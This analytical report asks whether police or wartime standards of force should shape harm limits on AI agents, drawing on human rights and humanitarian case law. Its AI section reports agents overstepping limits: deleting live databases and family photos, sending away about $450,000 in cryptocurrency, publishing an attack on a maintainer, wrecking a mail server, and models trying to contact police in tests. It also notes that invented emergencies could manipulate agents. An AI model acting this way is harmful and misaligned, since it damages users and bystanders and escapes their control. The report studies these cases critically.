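# Police and Wartime Standards of Force as Models for Limiting Harm by AI Agents

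## Two sets of rules on harming people, and what they have to do with AI agents

International law contains two sets of rules on when officials may injure or kill someone. The policing standard covers force in law enforcement and comes mainly from human rights law. The wartime standard covers attacks in armed conflict and comes from international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit what the parties to a war may do. The two standards use many of the same terms but can lead to opposite conclusions on the same facts. They are relevant to AI because companies now sell AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and somebody has to decide how much harm such a system may do during a task.

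In January 2012, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, put this case to 22 practitioners and academics in Geneva: during a civil war, the army finds out that a rebel fighter is asleep at home with his family, in an area the government controls. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) records their answers. Under the wartime standard, the army may attack the man in his sleep if it takes care to spare his family and neighbours and does not expect excessive harm to them. Under the policing standard, it must try to arrest him, and soldiers may shoot to kill only if the arrest is at risk and he poses an imminent threat to life.

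The experts split over which standard governed the case. A small majority chose the wartime standard, mainly because it was made for armed conflict and depends on the man's status as a fighter, not on what he is doing. The minority chose the police standard because he was isolated, asleep and could be arrested. Most of the majority still thought a reasonable commander would probably order a capture, since prisoners have intelligence value and armies want the population's goodwill. But they saw this as a matter of policy and thought a commander who chose to kill the man would break no law.

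### The policing standard

The policing standard rests on the right to life. Most human rights treaties forbid "arbitrary" killing without listing what counts as arbitrary. But Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights accepts a death only where the force was "absolutely necessary" for one of three aims: to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot or insurrection. Two United Nations documents, a code of conduct for law enforcement officials (1979) and a set of basic principles on force and firearms (1990), add detail. Neither is binding, though human rights bodies regularly use them to judge whether a killing was arbitrary.

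The ICRC's 2022 factsheet *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* distinguishes necessity from proportionality. Necessity means that officials may use force only if other means have failed or show no promise of working, and then only the minimum needed to achieve a legitimate aim. Proportionality requires them to weigh the harm that force may do, to the suspect as well as to bystanders, against the gravity of the threat. If a gunshot is the only way to stop a fleeing shoplifter, firing would meet the test of necessity but still be unlawful, because the shoplifter endangers nobody's life.

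The standard also applies before and after force is used. Officials must plan an operation to avoid force if they can, a duty the European Court of Human Rights developed in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). Afterwards, the state must report and investigate deaths and injuries.

Strictly speaking, human rights law binds only states, with a partial exception for armed groups that hold territory and act like a government. It applies in peacetime and, on the majority view, in war. Most of the experts in Geneva rejected the idea that police always work under one standard and soldiers under the other, because soldiers who control a riot are doing police work.

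### The wartime standard

The wartime standard starts from the assumption that armies will use force, because each side is trying to defeat the other. Its main sources are the Hague Regulations of 1907, the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and customary law. The parties to a conflict must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (distinction). They must not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take precautions to avoid or reduce that harm. These rules bind states and non-state armed groups equally, but only in an armed conflict and for acts connected with it.

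Necessity limits force much less in war than in policing. The law of war presumes that attacking a lawful target is necessary, so nobody has to show that a fighter was dangerous at that moment. The proportionality test also excludes harm to the fighter and protects only the civilians and civilian objects around him. Because "proportionate" means something different in policing, readers need to know which standard a writer is using. *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts* (Boddens Hosang, 2017) makes these different meanings a main theme, and adds that modern military operations often work under much tighter limits than the law sets, for political reasons.

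The table gives the main differences as Gaggioli reports them.

| | Policing standard | Wartime standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target of lethal force | Only a person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury | Combatants and fighters at any time, unless they are out of the fight; civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities |
| Capture or kill | Capture; killing is a last resort to protect life | Killing may come first; experts dispute whether an easy and safe capture has priority |
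| Incidental harm to bystanders | Officials must avoid it as far as possible | Lawful unless excessive compared with the expected military advantage |
| Less-lethal means | The state must supply them, and officials must use them where possible | No general duty; the law bans only certain weapons and methods |
| Duty to investigate | At least whenever someone alleges a violation of the right to life | Suspected war crimes and certain deaths in captivity, but not every death |

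Two entries in the table are less clear-cut than they look. The European Court has accepted that a bystander's death can be lawful under the policing standard if the force was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. On capture, the ICRC holds that soldiers may kill a lawful target unless it is clear that they could capture him without additional risk to themselves. Boddens Hosang replies that state practice does not support even that restraint as a legal requirement.

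### What an AI agent does, and whom it can hurt

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with real effects, such as sending messages, changing files, spending money or moving a machine. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 individual actions by its customers' agents. Nearly half were software engineering. Agents also made restaurant reservations, sorted customer requests, traded cryptocurrency, retrieved patients' medical records and, in one cluster, relocated containers of metallic sodium in laboratories, though some of these actions may have been simulations. About 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still roughly 8,000 actions in this sample alone. The data come from one provider around the start of 2026, and a Claude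 model classified the actions.

The best source on the harms is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories. In 242 of them, the system was acting largely on its own. These are cases that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

Lost data is the most familiar kind of harm. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent changes. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Another agent, asked to tidy a user's desktop, removed a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files and found deletions in 39% of them and harm outside the agent's own project in 42%.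 Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly unrecoverable.

Agents can lose money just as quickly. One agent, asked only to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes another that sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, which its operator estimated was worth about $450,000. The stranger had asked for about $320.

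People can also lose access to something they depend on. Wang and colleagues report that an Amazon agent with an engineer's elevated permissions took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. A bank's agent could similarly cut off a single customer by freezing their account on a mistaken suspicion of fraud. In such cases the victim may never have heard of the agent. When a coding agent erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings, TechRound reported. Those customers were bystanders in the sense relevant to both legal standards. The hosting company later helped recover the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*.

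An agent can harm people through what it tells others. One agent looked up a volunteer maintainer and published an attack on his character after he rejected its contribution to a software project. An agent might also report someone to the authorities. An account published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes research tests in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police when asked to do something possibly illegal. Its author knew of no case in ordinary use. If a model misread the situation, an innocent person could face an investigation.

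AI agents can physically injure people only through machines. Wang and colleagues count a fatal Tesla trip as an agent failure. The driver was using Autopilot and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. The lab agents that handle sodium could also injure people, even if nothing has gone wrong with them.

Many of these incidents look like plain error, which no rule about permissible harm would have prevented by itself. Others involve a choice of means. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change a password, but it wrecked its own mail server instead, which also cut off its owner's email. A police officer who skipped a milder option like this would have violated the requirement of last resort, however good the aim. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue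 kept by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and a rule about means is relevant to these cases.

### How far the analogy goes

Neither standard applies to these agents as law. A firm that runs a booking agent is not a state or a party to an armed conflict, and a court cannot hold the agent responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. Legal scholars who connect the right to life with harm from AI, as in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), derive a duty on states to regulate the technology.

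Legal tests written for people may also stop working when software takes their place. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) studies how directly a civilian's act must cause harm, a test that helps decide whether the civilian has joined the fighting. The tools for applying this test rely on there being identifiable people further down the chain of events, and an autonomous cyber operation may have none.

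Both standards deal mostly with death and serious injury, whereas AI agents have so far damaged mostly data, money and reputations. The experts in Geneva considered only force against persons, and human rights law treats damage to objects under other headings, such as the right to property or to private life. But wartime proportionality counts damage to civilian objects as well as the loss of civilian lives, and the policing rules on necessity cover handcuffs and restraint by hand as well as guns.

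A probably more serious problem is that an agent has no mandate comparable to a police officer's and no enemy comparable to a soldier's. States have a duty to keep order, and the power to use force goes with it, but an agent has only a user's instructions. In civilian life it meets nobody who is a lawful target by status, and it will seldom deal with anyone who threatens a life, so nearly everyone it can hurt is a bystander. The wartime permission to attack fighters therefore has no counterpart for agents, and only that standard's tolerance of incidental harm and its duty to take precautions remain.

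So the structure of the two standards might carry over to AI agents, but their legal force does not. That structure would take the form of a harm constraint, a rule that limits the harm an AI agent may do or risk while it pursues a task. Developers already write such rules for their models, and it makes a practical difference which standard a rule is modelled on. Suppose an agent must restore a company's booking system, and the only quick repair would wipe out a day's reservations belonging to another firm's customers. Under a constraint modelled on the wartime standard, the agent may go ahead once it has taken feasible precautions, so long as the customers' loss is not excessive compared with the benefit of a quick repair. Under one modelled on the policing standard, it may go ahead only if the repair prevents a harm at least as serious as the customers' loss and no less harmful option would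 work, including waiting or asking. Which of the two standards should shape the limits on general AI agents that act in civilian life?

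## When wartime rules apply

The wartime standard applies only in an armed conflict, no matter how dangerous a peacetime situation is. A developer who wanted to model an AI agent's harm constraint on it would therefore have to explain why the agent should have wartime permissions in peacetime.

### What counts as an armed conflict

The usual starting point for deciding whether wartime rules apply is a 1995 decision in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later convicted of war crimes. The tribunal held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other. It also exists when there is protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups within a state. The threshold for conflicts between states is low, and under the Geneva Conventions a government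 cannot avoid the rules by denying that it is at war.

Wartime rules apply to a conflict within a state only if it passes two tests, intensity and organisation. The tribunal's later judgments assessed intensity from factors such as the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, and how many people died or fled. For organisation, they looked for signs such as a command structure and the ability to plan operations and enforce discipline. Riots and isolated acts of violence do not meet these tests, and neither do most criminal gangs. At the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva, one participant proposed a "third way" that would let governments use the wartime standard against powerful drug cartels even without an armed conflict. Gaggioli reports that many of the others thought this dangerous and replied that the policing standard is flexible enough for any violence outside armed conflict.

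According to the *Tadić* decision, once a conflict exists, the law of war applies throughout the territory of the warring states or, in a civil war, all the territory that a party controls, even where there is no fighting. But it covers only acts connected with the conflict, so a man who kills his neighbour over a debt commits ordinary murder even in a country at war.

An attacker also needs a lawful target: a military objective, a combatant, a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC defines a fighter as a member of an armed group whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. *The Law Enforcement Paradigm under the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Aviv Yeini, 2019) sets out the ICRC's test for whether a civilian is taking a direct part. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected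 people and objects. The harm must follow in one causal step, and the act must be designed to support one party against another. If in doubt, soldiers must presume the person is a protected civilian.

This test excludes many people who help an enemy. In Afghanistan, some NATO commanders wanted to treat drug lords as direct participants because their trade financed the Taliban. Many contributing countries objected, and operations against the drug trade became law enforcement. Most of the experts in Geneva agreed with that outcome, since almost everyone who works in a country at war contributes something to its war effort.

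### Katyr-Yurt and Beslan

The European Court of Human Rights has applied the policing standard to violence on a very large scale. *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005) concerned the bombing of Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village that held between 18,000 and 25,000 people, many of whom had fled fighting elsewhere. On 4 February 2000, a large group of Chechen fighters entered the village after escaping from Grozny. The Russian commander called in jets, which dropped unguided bombs with a damage radius of more than a kilometre. Zara Isayeva's family heard that the army was letting residents leave, and set off in a minibus. A bomb exploded near it and killed her son and three nieces, the youngest of them six years old. The government counted 46 civilians, 53 of its servicemen and over 180 fighters dead, while Isayeva put the civilian deaths at more than 150.

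Most people would call this a battle, but the court judged it "against a normal legal background" and asked whether the force was absolutely necessary. It did so because Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency in Chechnya, and had not derogated from the European Convention (formally suspended some of its obligations because of a war or public emergency). Russia defended itself in the same terms, arguing that the bombing was necessary to protect people from unlawful violence. In the full judgment, available on the BAILII database, the court accepted that the insurgency called for exceptional measures, which could include combat aircraft and artillery. But it held that the main aim had to be to protect life, and that dropping such bombs on a populated area without evacuating it first was incompatible with that aim. *Abuyeva and Others v. Russia* (2010), a European Court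 of Human Rights judgment on the same bombing, records that commanders knew the fighters might come but the authorities told the residents nothing.

The court wrote that Russia had used these weapons "outside wartime", though the fighting in Chechnya almost certainly met the *Tadić* tests for an armed conflict. *Isayeva* is weak evidence on which law prevails in war, because Russia did not invoke the law of war and the court did not compare the two standards. Some of the experts in Geneva dismissed the court's case law for this reason. The Convention lets a state derogate from the right to life for deaths that result from lawful acts of war, but Gaggioli notes that no European state had done so by 2013. *Isayeva* is better evidence for the narrower claim that heavy fighting and the use of the army do not by themselves displace the policing standard.

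The European Court of Human Rights' *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) confirms this. On 1 September 2004, armed attackers seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and held more than 1,100 people in a gymnasium rigged with explosives. Two days later, explosions went off in the gymnasium, the attackers shot at hostages who tried to escape, and state forces stormed the building. About 334 civilians died, including 186 children. The court accepted that by then the authorities had no choice but to use force. It still found, by five votes to two, that they had violated the right to life, because they had fired powerful indiscriminate weapons while hostages and attackers were close together.

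The emergency affected how strictly the court reviewed the operation. Gavron and Clifford (2017), in *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment*, quote the court's statement that absolute necessity allows "different degrees of scrutiny", depending on how far the authorities controlled the situation and what other constraints they faced. Commanders who had to act within minutes got some leeway, but they still had to meet the test of absolute necessity. The court also declined to review political choices, such as whether to negotiate. Gavron represented some of the applicants, so the article's praise for the judgment is not neutral, but the quoted passage is clear. Russia's Ministry of Justice rejected the ruling and claimed that the security services' weapons had caused no casualties, which VOA's *Russia Says Beslan Ruling 'Absolutely Groundless'* rates as false.

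### The Gaza border protests

Israel's Supreme Court was much more permissive in *Yesh Din v. IDF Chief of Staff* (2018). From 30 March 2018, tens of thousands of Palestinians gathered near the fence between Gaza and Israel. Many protested peacefully, and some held public readings and weddings there. Others threw stones and petrol bombs, flew burning kites across the border or tried to damage the fence. Israeli soldiers responded with tear gas, water cannon and live fire. Al Mezan, a Palestinian human rights organisation cited by Aviv Yeini, counted 203 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries in the first six months.

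Al Mezan and five other organisations asked the court to strike down the army's rules on opening fire. They argued that the protests were civilian events and that the policing standard applied to them, even if the area was a combat zone. The government replied that the law of armed conflict contains its own law enforcement standard. The organisations had expected it to argue instead that the protesters were taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the standard the government described, soldiers could use potentially lethal force as a last resort against a danger to life, even if the danger was not yet immediate. They could also shoot "central inciters" in the legs to prevent a mass breach of the fence. The government reasoned that if a crowd got through the fence, soldiers would have to shoot far more people to stop it.

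The court accepted this position and dismissed the petition, although it never saw the rules. The army had classified them, and the petitioners objected to a hearing in which only the government could show them to the judges. Under Israeli law, the court could then presume that the rules were lawful.

Aviv Yeini argues that the ruling lets states pick the rules they like from both standards. In policing, the danger must be immediate, which a United Nations expert has described as a matter of seconds. In war, incitement does not count as direct participation in hostilities, because other people must first decide to act on it. Neither standard therefore permits shooting people for incitement. The legal basis was also weak. Treaty rules on escaping prisoners of war and on occupied territory do require police methods during a war, but they apply only where the state controls the people concerned,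 and Israel denied that it occupied Gaza. The government also cited the report of an Israeli inquiry, but that report is not binding law and kept the requirement of immediate danger.

The government's argument about prevention has some merit. If waiting would have led to more deaths, early shots at the legs might have saved lives. But the argument depends on predicting what a crowd will do, and under it soldiers may shoot people who do not yet endanger anyone. Aviv Yeini acknowledges that thick smoke and the closeness of peaceful protesters to violent ones made the situation hard, but still concludes that the policing standard should have applied.

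### Riots and checkpoints

Even in an undisputed armed conflict, soldiers may have to follow the policing standard. The ICRC gave its experts a case set in a capital city during a civil war. More than a hundred people protest against the government's repression of the rebels. Some of them start to throw rocks at the soldiers, and fighters hidden in the crowd open fire with rifles. Gaggioli reports that the vast majority of the experts held that both standards apply at once. Soldiers may attack the fighters if they do not expect excessive harm to the crowd. They must escalate step by step against the people throwing rocks, from a warning to less-lethal force, with lethal force as a last resort. The law of war is sometimes stricter than the policing standard. For example, it bans tear gas as a method of warfare, although soldiers may use it against rioters.

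Several experts doubted that soldiers could do this in practice, since fighters in a crowd may look like everyone else. Some suggested a single escalation procedure for the whole crowd. The meeting report did not include the ICRC's own view, but the ICRC has since endorsed using both standards in parallel. The ICRC adds that where soldiers cannot tell rioters from fighters, treating the whole situation as law enforcement may be appropriate.

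In another case, a car speeds towards an army checkpoint and ignores an order to stop. If the soldiers know that the driver is a fighter, they may shoot under the wartime standard. If they know that he is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, the policing standard applies. Usually they don't know which he is, and the experts broadly agreed that the soldiers must then escalate step by step, but disagreed about why. Many derived this duty from the wartime rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. Others argued that a person of unknown status counts as a civilian, so only the policing standard can justify force. The ICRC likewise derives the duty from human rights law.

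Whichever argument is right, soldiers who are unsure of a person's status use police methods even during a war. This is relevant to AI agents because they often know very little about the people their actions affect.

### Which body of law prevails

The two standards conflict most sharply when soldiers could arrest a lawful target, as with the fighter asleep at home. Some lawyers hold that the law of war then displaces the human rights rules on force because it is the more specific law, or *lex specialis*. They rely on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court said that the right to life continues in war but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary. They also argue that an army would have to treat fighters like civilians if it could attack them only when they posed an immediate threat. This argument works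 best for wars between states, where the treaties define who is a combatant. The treaties contain no such definition for civil wars, and rebels often wear no uniform. In its 2005 judgment on the fighting in the Congo, the court said that both bodies of law had to be considered and did not repeat the phrase *lex specialis*.

Another view is that the standard likely to lead to fewer deaths should prevail, which is usually the policing standard. Some experts in Geneva reached a similar result by treating policing as the default in civil wars and the wartime standard as the exception. This approach gives people more protection, but a few participants objected to imposing human rights duties in armed conflict at all. They argued that the government would have to fight under stricter rules than its enemy, because rebels are mostly not bound by human rights law.

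Others would let control and location decide which rules apply. On this view, the firmer the government's hold on an area and the calmer the area, the stronger the case for an arrest. The vast majority of the experts rejected location as a legal test, partly because it would encourage fighters to operate from outside the conflict zone. They also said control was hard to assess, since an army may control a house but not the village around it. One expert thought such factors suited judges who review an operation afterwards, but not soldiers who must decide in seconds. The objection is reasonable, though control mattered to the European Court in *Tagayeva*.

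Limiting harm by AI agents in civilian life does not require settling this dispute, because all of these views assume an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, only the policing standard governs the use of force.

### AI agents and declared emergencies

An AI agent that books travel or maintains a company's servers does not meet the conditions for the wartime standard, even in a country at war, because its work is unconnected to the fighting and the people it might harm are not lawful targets. The agent is not a combatant, meaning a member of the armed forces who may lawfully fight and whom the enemy may lawfully attack. It also has no responsible command, meaning superiors who must prevent their subordinates from violating the law of war and may have to answer for violations. A user who gives an agent a task does not have that role.

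A grave emergency does not by itself call for the wartime standard. Suppose that an agent maintains a water company's software and discovers that intruders are altering the chemical dosing. It might have to cut a network connection at once, even though some customers would lose access to their accounts. A constraint modelled on the policing standard could allow this, because the agent would avert a much more serious harm and might have no milder option that worked in time. In the cases of Katyr-Yurt and Beslan, where the danger was far greater, the European Court accepted that force could be justified, and it did so without relying on the wartime standard.

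It is harder to say whether wartime rules apply to a large cyberattack. Most international lawyers accept that a cyber operation by one state against another can start an armed conflict if it kills people or destroys things as a bomb would. They disagree about operations that only delete data or interrupt services. An attack by a criminal gang would have to meet the tests of intensity and organisation, which is very unlikely without physical violence. Even in a real conflict, attackers often work through computers that belong to uninvolved people, so an agent that struck back could easily harm bystanders. A company that joined in would not gain a soldier's legal privileges, and its staff might count as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, whom the enemy could attack and later prosecute.

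A developer could still build in an exception that lets the agent follow the wartime standard whenever it concludes that the situation is serious enough. The best argument for this is that an emergency may leave no time to reach a human. But governments have not used this kind of discretion well. Russia called its campaign in Chechnya counter-terrorism, used the weapons of war there, and had a law that exempted its personnel from liability for the damage. In *Yesh Din*, the Israeli government relied on an armed conflict to avoid human rights law and then proposed its own version of the policing rules. Under the law of war, whether a conflict exists is a question of fact, so a government's label does not settle it.

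An AI agent would be a worse judge of when the exception applies than the Russian or Israeli government. Much of its information comes from messages and web pages that other people wrote, so anyone who wanted it to cause harm could invent an emergency. An agent trained to complete tasks may also be too ready to conclude that the exception applies, because that would remove an obstacle to completing its task. Both governments at least had to defend their decisions in court, whereas an agent's mistake may stay hidden until somebody notices the damage. If developers want such an exception at all, someone other than the agent should decide when it applies, using evidence that does not come only from the agent.

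## Force as a last resort: the absolute necessity test

The test of absolute necessity in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights has four parts. Force must serve a lawful aim, respond to a real and imminent threat, be used only when nothing less harmful would work, and stop once the need for it ends. Article 2 itself contains little more than a list of aims and the words "absolutely necessary", so most of the detail comes from court judgments and UN documents.

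### The parts of the test

The only aims Article 2(2) allows are defence against violence, arrest and riot control. Protecting property is not among them, so a guard may not shoot a thief just to save the goods. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025), the list mainly describes when officials may use force that might kill unintentionally, and only secondarily when they may kill on purpose. "Absolutely necessary" is a stricter test than "necessary in a democratic society", which the court applies when a state restricts rights such as privacy or free speech.

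A lawful aim justifies the use of firearms only when there is also a serious threat. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) allow officers to use firearms against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or stop that person's escape. Officers may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Imminence matters partly because officers with more time have more options, such as calling a negotiator or clearing the street.

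The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a similar position. Its *General comment No. 36* (2018) calls life the supreme right and allows no derogation from it, even in armed conflict. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) reports that the Committee requires a lawful killing to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate to its aim, and requires the law to provide safeguards against abuse. The Committee also rules out lethal force against an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to others.

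The requirement to use less harmful means applies to governments as well as individual officers. The UN principles ask states to equip police with a range of weapons and protective gear, so that a gun is not their only choice. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), security forces faced a violent demonstration without batons, riot shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. They used machine guns and killed the applicant's son. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, which means that a state cannot justify lethal force on the ground that police had no alternatives if it failed to supply them.

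Force must also end when the reason for it does, because Article 2 permits "no more than" what is absolutely necessary. Officers must then get medical help to anyone they have hurt. In *Ahmet Özkan and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the court accepted that soldiers had to return heavy fire when someone shot at them from a village. But two children had died, and the court found a violation because the soldiers did not check afterwards whether they had hit any civilians.

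Officers can meet the test. In *Mendy v. France* (2018), for instance, the court accepted the fatal shooting of a mentally disturbed man who was threatening someone's life with a knife.

### Three deaths in Gibraltar

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In early 1988, the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities learned that the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, planned to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar on 8 March. Soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit, came to help the local police arrest the bombers. Under their written rules, they could open fire only if they reasonably believed that someone was endangering life or about to do so, and only if they had no other way to prevent it.

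The soldiers' briefing was much less cautious than these rules. Officers told them that three known IRA members, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, would bring in a car bomb. They said the three would almost certainly be armed, would set off the bomb by remote control, and might do so if confronted. The planners had considered that the group might first park an empty car to reserve a space, but thought this unlikely.

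On Sunday 6 March, Savage parked a white Renault near the site of the ceremony and fiddled with something between the seats before he got out. McCann and Farrell later crossed the border on foot. Nobody stopped them, although a surveillance team and an arrest group were nearby. The three met, looked at the car and walked away. A bomb-disposal adviser then inspected the Renault from outside for less than two minutes. He noticed an old aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out, but the soldiers on the street understood that there was definitely a bomb.

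At 3.40 pm, the police commissioner signed a form that handed control to the soldiers. Minutes later, two of them closed in on McCann and Farrell, who were walking towards the border. By chance, a police car sounded its siren nearby. McCann looked round and moved his hand across his body, and Farrell seemed to reach for her handbag. The soldiers thought both were going for a detonator and shot them. Seconds later, two other soldiers shot Savage when he spun round and moved his arm towards his pocket.

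All four soldiers shot to kill, and kept firing until they were sure that nobody could press a button. Eight bullets hit Farrell, five hit McCann and sixteen hit Savage, some probably as he reached the ground or just after. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the Renault contained no bomb. Two days later, police found the bomb in another car in Marbella, Spain. The bomb had 64 kilograms of explosive and two timers, but nobody had connected it.

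A Gibraltar jury heard 79 witnesses and found, by nine votes to two, that the killings were lawful. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the court did, found no violation by eleven votes to six, but the court found a violation by ten votes to nine.

All nineteen judges rejected the families' allegation that the government had planned an execution, and agreed that the soldiers' own actions had not violated Article 2. The soldiers honestly believed, on the information they had, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion. The court held that an honest belief, even a mistaken one, can justify force if the official has good reasons for it at the time. It clarified this test in *Armani Da Silva v. United Kingdom* (2016).

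The majority held that the breach lay in the planning and control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar although they expected a bomb, and the court thought that the danger to the population outweighed the risk of having too little evidence for a trial. The authorities had also made too little allowance for error. The three might have been on a reconnaissance mission, for example, and it was not obvious that people walking towards the border were about to detonate a bomb in the town. The planners had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties, and the soldiers were trained to shoot to kill once they opened fire. Together, these choices made the deaths almost unavoidable.

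The nine dissenters, who included the court's president, accused the majority of relying on hindsight. They argued that if the police had stopped the suspects at the border, the suspects might have had to be released, and the IRA could have tried again. Once a known bomb-maker had parked a car near the target, the authorities had to assume it held a bomb. A soldier who knew only that there was probably a bomb would have had to react in the same way, and a wounded suspect could still have pressed a button to detonate it.

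The dissenters are probably right that better information would not have changed what the soldiers did in the last few seconds. But that doesn't answer the criticism of the decision at the border, where the authorities still had a milder option and more time. The dissenters also examined the planning in detail and thought it adequate, so the narrow vote reflects a dispute about the facts more than about the test. The court refused to award compensation for the deaths because the three people killed had intended to plant a bomb.

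### Shooting a fugitive who endangers nobody

The authorities in Gibraltar believed that many lives were at stake, but the two fugitives in the European Court of Human Rights case *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005) threatened nobody. Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov were 21-year-old conscripts in an army construction unit, serving short sentences for absence without leave. In July 1996 they walked away from a building site, and four days later military police found them at the home of Angelov's grandmother. When they ran, a major shouted warnings, fired into the air and then shot them with an automatic rifle as they climbed a fence. He testified that he had aimed at their feet, but one bullet hit Petkov in the chest from the front.

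Bulgarian prosecutors closed the case because the major had followed the military police regulations, which let officers shoot any fugitive soldier who did not surrender after an oral warning and a warning shot, however minor his offence. The court unanimously held that this rule was incompatible with Article 2. Police may not, in principle, use lethal force to arrest someone if they know that he endangers nobody and do not suspect him of a violent offence, even if he may get away. The major also had alternatives to shooting, since he had a jeep and three colleagues in a small village at midday, and police had caught Angelov at the same house before. But the court would have found a violation even if he had had no alternative.

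If every effective option is too harmful, officials must give up the lawful aim, as with the fleeing shoplifter. Bulgaria no longer contested this part of the case before the Grand Chamber, so the judges had no opposing argument to answer. The principle also gives less guidance when the police cannot tell whether a fugitive is dangerous.

The United States Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence after a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner had no weapon, but state law let police use any necessary force against a fleeing suspect. The Court held that under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures, an officer may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and he has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant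 threat of death or serious injury.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set a looser general test. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice to stop an insulin reaction, hurried into a shop, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Officers handcuffed him, ignored his explanations and left him with injuries including a broken foot. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts and told them to ask whether a reasonable officer on the scene could have acted this way. The relevant factors are the seriousness of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he resists or flees.

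Under *Graham*, an officer need not choose the least harmful means of achieving the lawful aim. Several responses may be reasonable, and American appeals courts have generally allowed officers to choose among them. Under Article 2, by contrast, a state has to explain why a milder response would not have been enough.

The difference is smaller in split-second decisions. The European Court of Human Rights does not substitute its own view for that of an officer who reacted in the heat of the moment to an honestly perceived danger. In *McCann*, the court found that Gibraltar's constitution, which required only that force be "reasonably justifiable", did not differ enough from the absolute necessity test to be a violation on its own. The European test is stricter mainly about what happens before the confrontation, although the Supreme Court held in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) that American judges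 must also look beyond the moment of the shooting.

### Necessity in war

Military necessity permits the measures that an army needs to defeat its enemy and that the law of war does not prohibit. On the usual reading, the treaties' rules on who may be a target already take necessity into account. The ICRC put to its experts the case of a rebel fighter asleep at home. On that reading, the army may kill him even if two soldiers could walk in and handcuff him.

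The ICRC challenged this reading in 2009 in Section IX of its guidance on direct participation in hostilities, which limits force against a lawful target to what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. In the guidance's example, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an air force by phone. If the opposing side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to capture him without additional risk to themselves or to people nearby, and should then not kill him. The ICRC expected the restriction to matter little on a conventional battlefield, but it would matter a great deal for the sleeping fighter, because the government controlled the area.

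Section IX contributed to a dispute over the whole guidance. Several experts whom the ICRC had consulted asked it to remove their names, and it published the document without a list of participants. W. Hays Parks, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense who had attended the meetings, argued in 2010 that Section IX had no basis in treaties or state practice and applied police rules to war. Nils Melzer, who wrote the guidance for the ICRC, replied that the section rules out only manifestly unnecessary killings and does not hold soldiers to the police requirement to use the least harmful means.

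In 2013, Ryan Goodman found support for a limited duty to capture in the drafting history of the 1977 Additional Protocols, but Michael Schmitt disputed that reading. State practice supports the critics of such a duty, because few armies accept it as law. But their objection that soldiers cannot fight like police has little force where soldiers control the area, have time to plan and face no additional risk, which are the only situations where Section IX has practical effect.

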